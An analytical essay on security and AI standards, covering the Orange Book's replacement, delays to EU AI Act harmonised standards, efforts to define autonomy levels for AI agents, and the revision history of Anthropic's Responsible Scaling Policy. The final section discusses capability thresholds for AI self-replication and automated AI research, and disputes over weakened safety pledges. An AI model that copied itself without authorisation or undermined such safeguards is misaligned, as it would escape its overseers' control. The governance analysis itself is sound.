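American officials published a draft replacement for the Orange Book around the end of 1992 but never finished it. In June 1993 the organizations behind the North American and European criteria began merging them into one set, the Common Criteria. They completed a first version in January 1996, tried it on real products, and revised it extensively before issuing version 2.0 in 1998. That October the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to recognize one another's evaluations, as Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) reported.

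The Common Criteria list security features and assurance requirements in separate catalogues, and group the assurance requirements into seven packages, EAL 1 to EAL 7. According to NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998), the committee designed these packages so that earlier evaluations would remain useful. EAL 2 to EAL 7 roughly match the assurance in the Orange Book's classes C2 to A1, although there is no exact conversion.

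By August 1999 the American programme had stopped accepting new Orange Book evaluations but was still finishing some old ones, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*. *New Policy on Commercial Security Products Announced* (2000), a Pentagon press release, said that from January 2001 agencies should favour products evaluated under international standards when buying for national security systems, and that stricter rules would take effect in July 2002. The Department of Defense cancelled the Orange Book in October 2002 through Directive 8500.1. The National Research Council had called for new criteria in 1991, so replacing the classes took about eleven years.

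### Who paid for the change

Nobody seems to have published a total cost for the change. Under the original American programme, vendors paid to develop secure products and the government paid to evaluate them (Chokhani, 1992). When commercial laboratories took over the evaluations, vendors paid for those too.

Having two sets of criteria was especially expensive for companies that sold in several countries. Microsoft's Windows NT received a C2 rating in 1995 and an ITSEC rating of E3 in 1996. Some vendors also worried about showing confidential designs to foreign evaluators. On average, 38% of the evaluations completed each year from 1987 to 1999 were repeats, but many of these covered new versions of a product and would have been necessary anyway.

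Old ratings also slowed the change to the Common Criteria. Re-evaluating an upgraded product under the same criteria usually cost less than starting again under new ones, so in 1999 the Common Criteria accounted for fewer than one in five evaluations. Economists describe this kind of switching cost in disputes about lock-in. The first price estimates from American laboratories were also two to three times as high as British ones.

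The National Research Council had faced the same problem in 1991. It thought the classes bundled too much together, but because vendors had already invested heavily in them, it recommended building new criteria on the C2 and B1 features. That was probably sensible, but it meant that past spending on the old classes influenced the design of the new criteria.

### Whether the Orange Book was worth it

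The Orange Book gave buyers and vendors a common vocabulary. An agency could ask for "C2" in a contract without writing out pages of requirements, and a vendor knew roughly what to build. Evaluators gained experience by assessing many products that aimed for the same class. The programme also set the precedent for governments to evaluate commercial software. According to Lipner, 17 countries were conducting Common Criteria evaluations by 2015, and nine more accepted the results.

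Individual logins, audit logs and the other C2 features are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them without the Orange Book. The 1982 examples suggest many would have, since products with much of what C2 required were already on sale.

Lipner concludes that the harm probably outweighed the benefit. Researchers and vendors spent years on mandatory access control, formal models and documentation that few customers valued. The government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. In the late 1990s, people who searched commercial software for security flaws found that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. Lipner gives no figures, but if the finding is right, buyers could learn little from a rating about the danger they most wanted to avoid.

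The lower classes held up better than the higher ones, most likely because they described features that vendors could already sell. The higher classes were based on an incorrect prediction that customers would want military-style secrecy. A committee writing an agent standard now would run a similar risk if it defined its top levels in detail for products that hardly anyone uses yet.

Early Common Criteria evaluations separated features from assurance but still required many design documents, and by 2005 some member countries doubted that the process worked. They later moved towards narrow lists of features with specific tests. In 2014 the American programme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

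### One class for several properties

The National Research Council accepted that bundling requirements into a few fixed classes speeds up evaluation and steers demand towards a small number of products, so vendors can spread their costs over more customers. Fixed classes also protect inexperienced buyers from combinations that leave out something essential.

But bundling makes it hard to reward anything the classes don't mention. The government-funded LOCK project went beyond the requirements of A1, but no rating could show this. Evaluators sometimes noted "extra credit" when a product had features from a higher class, but its class stayed the same. A bundled scale is also harder to update, because changing one requirement changes the meaning of the whole class.

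Standards for AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose level 4 means that an agent asks before making large payments, keeps a log and has passed 500 outside tests. A refund agent that does the first two but has passed only 200 tests would miss level 4. If it were rated level 3 instead, a buyer would misjudge how it works with its manager. If a committee later raised the requirement to 1,000 tests, the meaning of every contract that mentioned level 4 would change, even though the agents still asked for approval in the same situations.

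A standard could instead define "asks before large payments" separately from how much that claim has been tested. A regulator could still require more tests for agents that act without approval, and raise the number without redefining any level. Buyers who want a single requirement could use something like the Common Criteria's "protection profiles", which combine features and assurance for one type of product, such as a firewall. A group of insurers could write a profile for refund agents and revise it after a bad year of claims without changing the one for coding agents.

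## The EU AI Act and the cost of late standards

The Orange Book's classes were ready years before most customers wanted them. The European Union had the opposite problem with the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers set deadlines for companies to meet a long list of duties, but the standards explaining how to comply were not ready in time. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties.

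### What a harmonised standard does

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, must manage risks, keep logs and let people oversee the system, among other things. The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

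Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail for the AI Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards bodies that the EU recognizes, are writing them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission checks each standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers.

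Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applicants. If there were a harmonised standard for logs, its engineers could follow it and expect regulators to accept the result. Until one is published, the company has to decide for itself what an adequate log contains, and may have to rebuild the log when the standard appears.

Without harmonised standards or a substitute, some manufacturers would lose both certainty and the option to assess their own compliance. Makers of certain products normally have that option if they follow the relevant standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus, they keep it for products containing high-risk AI only if they also apply harmonised standards, or substitutes issued by the Commission, for all the Act's high-risk requirements. If neither exists, they need an outside assessor.

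### How the standards fell behind

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due by 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report "significant delays" |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, due by 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for the first high-risk duties |

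The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, notes that the first request for standards came well before lawmakers adopted the Act. The committee therefore began with a draft law, and the Commission later had to revise the request to match the final text. In slides from early 2024, the Commission scheduled that revision for the middle of the year, but it came in June 2025.

In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission attributed the new deadline to the subject's technical complexity and novelty. The deadline was only ten weeks away. Kroet (2025) had reported two months earlier, in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026, so the Commission had little reason to think they would meet the deadline.

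The two bodies then shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition, so a standard could be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and promised to start on the next edition immediately, which should limit how long such faults last. The episode shows that a standard can be late for the law it supports and still be published before anyone has tested it.

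### How far the standards caused the postponement

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would have started the high-risk duties after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, or on a set final date if that came first. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and kept only the final dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. According to the National Law Review, the resulting law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

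Missing standards were a major reason for the postponement, but the European Union also blamed late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and several countries had not yet named their enforcement bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

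Different causes probably mattered for different systems. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor, so a shortage of assessors can't explain the delay for hiring or credit software. Providers of that software mostly lacked standards and guidance. A medical device maker might also have lacked an approved assessor. Standards delivered on time would therefore have removed the best argument for postponing the rules for the listed uses, but lawmakers might still have postponed the rules for products.

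Fixed dates give companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, the duties could take effect without them. The Commission's proposal had the same weakness, because its final dates applied with or without standards. But it also allowed the duties to start earlier if the standards were ready, which would have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to delay the standards. Companies could have acted on that reason because they have staff on the committee that writes the standards.

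### Who gained and who lost

The postponement gave providers of high-risk systems more time to comply, and it gave some a lasting exemption. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so delaying the duties lets more systems qualify. A provider can keep selling new copies of a hiring program first sold in November 2027 for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Agents that change every month would probably lose the exemption sooner, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

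The people these duties protect must wait sixteen months longer for protection in the listed uses and a year longer for AI in regulated products. These people include job applicants, borrowers and students whose applications or exams an AI system assesses. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 also paid for compliance earlier than their competitors had to.

The European Commission estimated that its proposal could save businesses and public administrations €297 million to €433 million, or less than one euro per EU resident. This estimate covers the whole package, including simpler paperwork for mid-sized firms. The Commission gave no separate figure for the postponement in its summary, and the estimate doesn't subtract any harm from leaving systems unregulated for longer. The Commission also did no formal impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real options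 to compare. That argument is hard to accept, because lawmakers later chose a different option for the dates.

### Whether industry used the delay to weaken the law

Critics object that companies used the late standards as an excuse to weaken the Act. Several of the Omnibus's changes had little to do with standards, which gives the objection some support. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some AI systems out of the high-risk category. The approaching deadline probably helped these changes pass, because blocking the bill would also have blocked the postponement.

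But lawmakers did not accept all of the Commission's proposals to lighten companies' duties. The Commission had wanted to turn companies' duty to train staff into a task for governments, but lawmakers kept a weaker version of the duty for companies. It had also proposed that providers no longer have to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Lawmakers kept this requirement but simplified the form. They also added a ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images of people without their consent.

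Nobody seems to have shown that companies slowed the standards on purpose. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, raised questions about transparency and the mix of experts on the standards committee. CEN-CENELEC replies to such concerns by pointing to the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including academics and campaign groups. Both positions could be right, because a committee can be open to everyone while the members who are paid for their time do most of the drafting. The criticism is stronger because the small drafting group drew on experts who were already active. The dispute continued after the Omnibus passed, and in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to enforce the Act in full (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

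### Levels of autonomy without a scale

The Act refers to levels of autonomy but never lists any. The legal definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, begins with a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describes a range from fully manual to fully autonomous and excludes only fully manual systems. An agent can therefore meet the definition whether it asks its user before every action or never asks.

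Autonomy also affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, because Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider of the hiring agent has to judge whether this means a recruiter's approval for each rejection, a weekly check of the log, or something else. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, including human oversight, but an autonomy scale isn't one of them.

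### How the Act applies to agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that agents need no category of their own because existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. For example, an agent that talks to people must meet the transparency rules, and an agent used for a high-risk purpose must meet the high-risk rules. The Commission calls these views preliminary. It adds that a model's level of autonomy can be a factor in whether the model counts as a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer.

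Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky's warning that the definitions may miss what agents do autonomously. The legal definition lists outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, and a payment is arguably none of these. I think the Commission has the better argument, because the list is only illustrative and paying a refund carries out a decision to pay it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and a numbered scale of autonomy wouldn't help it do so.

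Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement doesn't change this classification. A hiring agent that asks a recruiter to approve every step is still high-risk. A refund agent that pays customers without asking anyone would have a higher level on the user-role scale, but it normally wouldn't be high-risk because paying refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If several linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, regulators assess them as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the job among them.

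The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also make it harder to advertise a product for one use and classify it for another, because a provider's sales material counts toward the classification along with its technical documents. If a company promotes a general-purpose agent for use in hiring, forbidding that use in the terms of service won't keep the agent out of the high-risk category. In California, by contrast, the name "Full Self-Driving" did not affect the automation level of Tesla's car.

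Lawmakers gave agents one provisional label in the Omnibus. Outside assessors must use a list of codes to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess. "Agentic AI" appears only under the last code, for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The Commission can move it or create a new code without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. It can also change the list of high-risk uses this way, under stricter conditions. By comparison, the Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force.

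### Whether an autonomy scale would have helped

The late standards did harm because the law had fixed dates, which in Choi's framework increased the harm from waiting. Lawmakers can reduce that harm by asking for standards earlier or setting the dates later, but they can't safely assume that a committee will finish on time. This is a good reason to start work on agent standards before a law depends on them.

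The Act's late standards are a weaker reason to adopt a numbered scale. No duty in the Act starts at a particular autonomy level, so the lack of a scale did not delay any duty. If the EU had adopted a five-level scale in 2023, the provider of the hiring agent would still have lacked standards for its logs, its data and its accuracy tests. The scale would also have come two years before Feng and colleagues published theirs, when there were few agents to test it on.

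Article 14 offers the best case for a scale, because companies have to match oversight to a "level of autonomy" that nobody has defined. Regulators in 27 countries could interpret the phrase differently, and a company might have to redesign its agent for each of them. But a standard could solve this without a scale, by specifying which actions need approval beforehand, which a person must be able to stop, and which need only a log. A committee could number those arrangements, but the number alone wouldn't tell a provider how much oversight to build, because Article 14 also requires it to consider the risks and the context. An agent that rejects job applicants and one that schedules their interviews may both act without asking, but a mistaken rejection can keep someone from getting a job.

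## Who is writing standards for AI agents

Several organizations have started work on agent standards before any law depends on the results. Most of the work covers security, proof of identity, and connections between agents and other software. An international standard has included a table of automation levels since 2022, but most agent scales proposed since then copy the SAE driving levels or start from scratch.

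### NIST and its renamed centre

NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the initiative's three parts. NIST will help companies write standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. It will support open-source protocols, which are shared rules for how agents exchange messages with other software. It will also research agents' security and identity.

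The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions that they may be able to help shape the standards if they engage early, before procurement officers and supervisors rely on the standards.

So far NIST has worked mostly on security. In January, NIST (2026) asked the public how to protect agents from hijacking and other attacks. In February it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). If an agent asks a bank to move money, the bank needs to know which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent works for, and what that person has allowed. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, and NIST now plans a demonstration project. In October NIST published a second blog post on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*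 (2026).

Two more publications came out in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting about AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. A week later NIST released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December.

None of these projects appears to include an autonomy scale, although NIST tried one earlier in its ALFUS project for military vehicles. But the work on authorization could serve some of the same purposes through individual limits on what an agent may do. For example, software can enforce a $100 limit on an agent's refunds, and an insurer can read that limit, without anyone assigning the agent an autonomy level.

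The "SI" in the workshop's title stands for "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that word in place of "artificial intelligence". Some agencies still write "AI", but the NIST centre behind the initiative is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That name appears on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for AI developers. AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a reader could badly misjudge an "SI agent" that books train tickets. A government can evidently change its official vocabulary within weeks when, as in this case, no insurance premiums depend on the old word.

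### What the companies chose to share

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. It began with three donated projects (Linux Foundation, 2025). Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, which most agents in Staufer and colleagues' index support. The payments company Block gave goose, a framework for building agents that run on the user's own machine. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a simple format for telling coding agents how a project works.

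The Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each membership costs $350,000, according to It's FOSS. SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation* reported that Cisco, IBM, Okta and Oracle joined at the next tier. Another 97 members joined later. In Linux Foundation projects, a top-tier membership usually brings a seat on the governing board, which controls the budget. The programmers who maintain each project normally settle technical questions.

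The three projects help agents and tools work together, which probably explains why companies started there. Products that use different message formats can't connect, and customers complain to both vendors. A group of vendors has little reason to begin with autonomy levels, because products with different autonomy scales still connect, and the people who have trouble comparing them are buyers and insurers, who don't write the software.

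### The ISO table that few people use

ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, published *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on general-purpose AI, reproduces six degrees of automation from it.

| Degree | What the system does |
|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing without an operator in full control |
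| Assistance | Helps an operator |
| Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions alone, under outside control |
| Conditional automation | Sustains a specific job, with somebody or something ready to take over |
| High automation | Does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| Full automation | Does its entire mission without outside intervention |

Developers overlook this table, perhaps partly because ISO uses "autonomy" to mean something else. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. What Feng and colleagues call autonomy is close to what ISO calls automation. A coding agent that works all night on a bug its developer chose and releases the fix without asking is at the top of their scale. ISO would call it fully automated but not autonomous, because the developer set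 the goal.

The table is also hard to apply to agents. The refund agent, which pays small sums alone and asks a manager about large ones, could fit three of ISO's degrees. It could be partial automation because some functions run alone while the manager stays in control, conditional because the manager is ready to step in, or high because the agent does part of its mission without help. The user-role scale fairly clearly puts it at level 4, but ISO's degrees don't mention approval.

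The degrees of supervision also don't specify whether a human is involved. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* treats them as independent of who or what supervises, so a simple program could count as the supervisor. A regulator who wanted a person to check large payments would have to add that requirement separately.

ISO/IEC 22989 was published in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and predates most AI agent products. It covers everything from expert systems to robots. The standard defines terms, so buyers can't ask vendors for a test result or certificate based on it.

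People who know the standard still write new scales. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy* cites both ISO/IEC 22989 and the SAE driving levels, then defines six levels of its own, from "manual" to "machine only". The laboratory also supplies software that converts another project's AI-collaboration levels into the laboratory's levels.

ISO and IEC are already amending the vocabulary. National bodies voted between August and November 2025 on a draft amendment covering generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). Work on a second amendment began that October, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*. Either amendment could in principle have clarified the table, but the vote on generative AI came three years after the original text, and agents change every few months.

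ISO (2025) is a precedent for a separate document. It sets out levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machines, such as excavators, and defines the terms without setting requirements. In May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee for information technology, decided to survey its national members about future work, so a country that wanted a similar document for AI agents could propose one now.

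### The Cloud Security Alliance's invitation

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, has come closest to taking up autonomy levels for agents. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jim Reavis, proposed six levels in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. He called the article an invitation to a conversation and said he was "genuinely uncertain" whether the idea was worth developing.

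At level 0 the AI only informs people. At level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a whole plan, which the agent then carries out. At level 3 the agent acts alone within set limits and asks about anything outside them. At level 4 people watch for trouble and step in when they see it. At level 5 the agent can set its own goals, which matches ISO's definition of autonomy. Reavis included level 5 for completeness but thought no company should deploy such an agent today.

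This scale works well for some awkward cases. The coding agent that never asks but accepts interruptions fits level 4 here, though it has no place on the user-role scale. An engineer who approves a plan to rewrite fifty files and then leaves the agent to do it is using level 2.

Reavis would make higher levels harder to authorize. A department head might approve a level 1 agent and review it once a year, while a level 4 agent would need senior executives to accept the risk in writing and might need a weekly review. Software should enforce the limits too, because a policy against accessing live systems does little to stop an agent that has the password. Reavis also suggested that agents that issue payments may need extra controls at any level.

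The case for copying SAE's driving levels is weaker than Reavis suggests. The carmakers' own association complained in 2022 of persistent confusion about levels 2 and 3, although Reavis says that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand them. Reavis leaves the details open, asking whether three levels would be enough instead of six, whether one agent could have different levels for different actions, and how an auditor would check a claimed level. A committee would need to answer all three questions before an insurer could use a scale for agents.

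### Singapore and China

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. Companies can follow this advice without assigning the agent an autonomy level.

China's standard for driving automation, GB/T 40429, took effect in 2022 and has six levels numbered 0 to 5, like SAE's. But at level 2, the Chinese standard has the driver and the system watch the road together, while SAE's makes the driver responsible for watching it. A carmaker could assign the same number under both standards and still have to describe the driver's job differently. National scales for agents could diverge in the same way, and using the same numbers would make the difference easy to miss.

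### Why committees slow down

Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) measured how commercialization affected the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, between 1993 and 2003. Proposals took around two years on average, and they took longer as the internet became more commercial.

Harder technology could also explain the slowdown, so Simcoe compared documents that an organization endorsed as standards with its unendorsed documents, which give companies less to fight over. Harder technology alone should have slowed both. But as more participants came from companies, judging by their email addresses, the endorsed documents slowed relative to the rest.

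Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012) models disputes over standards as a waiting contest. Two firms back different proposals, neither can outvote the other, and the standard waits until one gives up. In a simple version, the deadlock lasts longer when the firms have more to gain from winning. Suppose winning is worth $1.2 million more to each firm than losing, and each month of deadlock costs each firm $100,000. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if the rival has at least about a one-in-twelve chance of giving up in that month. If both firms give up at that rate, the deadlock has about a one-in-six chance of ending each month and lasts about six months on average.

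If the prize grows to $12 million and the monthly cost stays the same, the average deadlock lasts five years. If delay also becomes ten times as expensive, the average stays at six months. Higher stakes slow a committee only if they grow faster than the cost of waiting. Simcoe's data suggest that this happened on the internet.

Waiting can help the better proposal win. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, each firm knows how good its own proposal is, and the firm with the better one is willing to hold out longer. But choosing at random immediately can be better than a long contest, and a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both. For an autonomy scale, how long a firm holds out would probably reveal less about the quality of its proposal. A firm might spend years holding out for a boundary that keeps its main product out of a certification scheme, even if assessors can't apply that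 boundary.

Firms can also avoid a difficult committee by going elsewhere. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied how the owner of a technology chooses an organization to endorse it. A friendly organization asks for fewer concessions, but its approval persuades fewer users. So owners of attractive technologies can choose friendly organizations, while owners of weaker technologies need endorsement from a tougher organization.

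The Model Context Protocol already had many users when Anthropic donated it, so it hardly needed a sceptical committee's endorsement. An untested autonomy scale would need one much more. This reasoning depends, however, on users being able to tell a lenient standards organization from a strict one. A procurement officer who sees "certified level 4" on a form may not know whether regulators or vendors wrote the definition.

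### Who gains from where the line falls

The most valuable boundary would be the one between supervised and unsupervised agents, since rules are likely to be stricter for unsupervised ones. Several scales put it at level 3. That is where agents first act without prior approval on Reavis's scale and, at least for actions of low or moderate importance, on the scale in Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. On Feng and colleagues' scale, agents keep asking for approval through level 4.

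A committee could classify any agent that acts without approval as unsupervised, or it could classify an agent as supervised if a person can watch and interrupt it. Companies that sell approval and access-control software would gain from the first, stricter definition. Makers of coding agents would gain from the looser one, because many of their experienced customers turn approvals off. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell coding agents and pay for top-tier membership of the Agentic AI Foundation.

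Developers and their customers could disagree because of liability. If developers had to pay for the mistakes of unsupervised agents, a retailer using a refund agent would want the low boundary, and the agent's developer would want the high one.

Large developers might sometimes prefer the low boundary, even if it covered their own products. Suppose certifying an unsupervised agent costs $2 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue and 40% for a start-up with $5 million. The large company might accept the cost because it would drive away smaller competitors.

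These conflicts are a good reason to agree early, while there are few certificates or contracts to protect. A developer that doesn't yet know whether next year's product will ask for approval has less reason to fight over the boundary. Once thousands of customers run its agent without approvals, the developer knows what a low boundary would cost and has more reason to oppose it.

### Who isn't on the committee

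But an early committee also has the fewest users and regulators. None of the Foundation's eight top-tier members is an insurer, a regulator or a consumer group. NIST takes comments from anyone, but a person whose refund was sent to the wrong account by an agent is unlikely to answer a request for information about agent security. Companies that build agents can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while a dental clinic that has just bought its first agent can't, and doesn't yet know what to ask for.

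Agreement may be easy at this stage partly because the people who would object are absent. SAE's committee defined level 3 before anyone could buy a level 3 car, so no owner could describe taking over from one. The levels were already in use when social researchers, who had interviewed self-driving developers and studied the industry for three years, argued in Technology and Society that the levels now benefit developers "far more than" the public.

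Early developers may also know more about their own plans than advocates of early agreement assume. A company that intends to sell unsupervised agents in two years can push for a high boundary now, while few outsiders understand why the boundary matters.

If a standards committee waited for users to join, contracts would already depend on its definitions, so the stakes of changing them would be high. The committee could instead pay some users to join early, as the EU already does for consumer groups and trade unions in European standards work. A few insurers, clinics and consumer groups could then question the definitions sooner, although they would not yet have many accidents to describe.

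## Anthropic's safety levels and other scales made to be revised

Adopting a scale early would be less risky if its developers could still change it once people were using it. Anthropic tried this in September 2023, when it published its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with the top levels undefined. The ASLs were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. They graded how dangerous a model was and what precautions it needed, not how autonomous it was, though greater autonomy was one factor that could move a model up a level.

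### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to match precautions to the germs they handle. ASL-1 was for systems with no serious risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it had a model at ASL-3. It so avoided one mistake of the Orange Book, which specified its highest class in detail even though hardly anyone bought products in that class.

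Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes in every version so far.

| Version | Date | Change to the levels or the autonomy thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without help needs ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | That ability now only prompts more tests; a new threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research; "ASL" now means a set of safeguards and no longer a kind of model |
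| 2.1 | March 2025 | The research threshold becomes two; Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; future thresholds call for a safety argument instead of a numbered level |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the research threshold |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | April and May 2026 | No change to autonomy |
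| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI that merely offsets a slowdown in progress doesn't meet the threshold |

The current research threshold is met under either of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if training becomes nine times as effective in a normal year, it would become 81 times as effective in a doubled year.

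Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold isn't met if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools brought it back to normal. Such tools double the pace relative to what it would have been without them, but they don't meet the threshold because progress might only continue at the same speed as before. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models rated the risk from automated research as low. On 5 November, the testing organization METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by that date. According to Zinner's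 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Whether Anthropic learned or moved its own line

Much of this history seems to show Anthropic learning from experience. Its first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this schedule pushed its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them. In 2024 Anthropic also published a list of its lapses, including tests finished three days late and tests that omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. When it dropped the promise to define each level in advance, it explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".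 A model might be dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, and a single level would not show the difference.

The 2024 change to the autonomy threshold is harder to judge, because outsiders could not easily tell whether the line had moved. Anthropic had tested for autonomy with five tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours each. A model reached the warning line at a 50% success rate, and it passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. Anthropic later decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't need ASL-3. A contributor to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the company had not clearly changed its policy but might have chosen a bad test.

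The case against Anthropic rests mostly on timing. Eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, to Claude Opus 4, it dropped the requirement that the ASL-3 security standard protect against sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it said that confidently ruling out the lower of its two research thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 ended its pledge to stop training if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition may be a good reason to drop the pledge, but it doesn't show that a category was badly drawn.

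*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the policy revisions, which Anthropic published with its reasons. The word fits the November announcement better, which Zinner found only in the filing to investors. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. But 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, and GovAI thinks the overall effect depends partly on how they respond.

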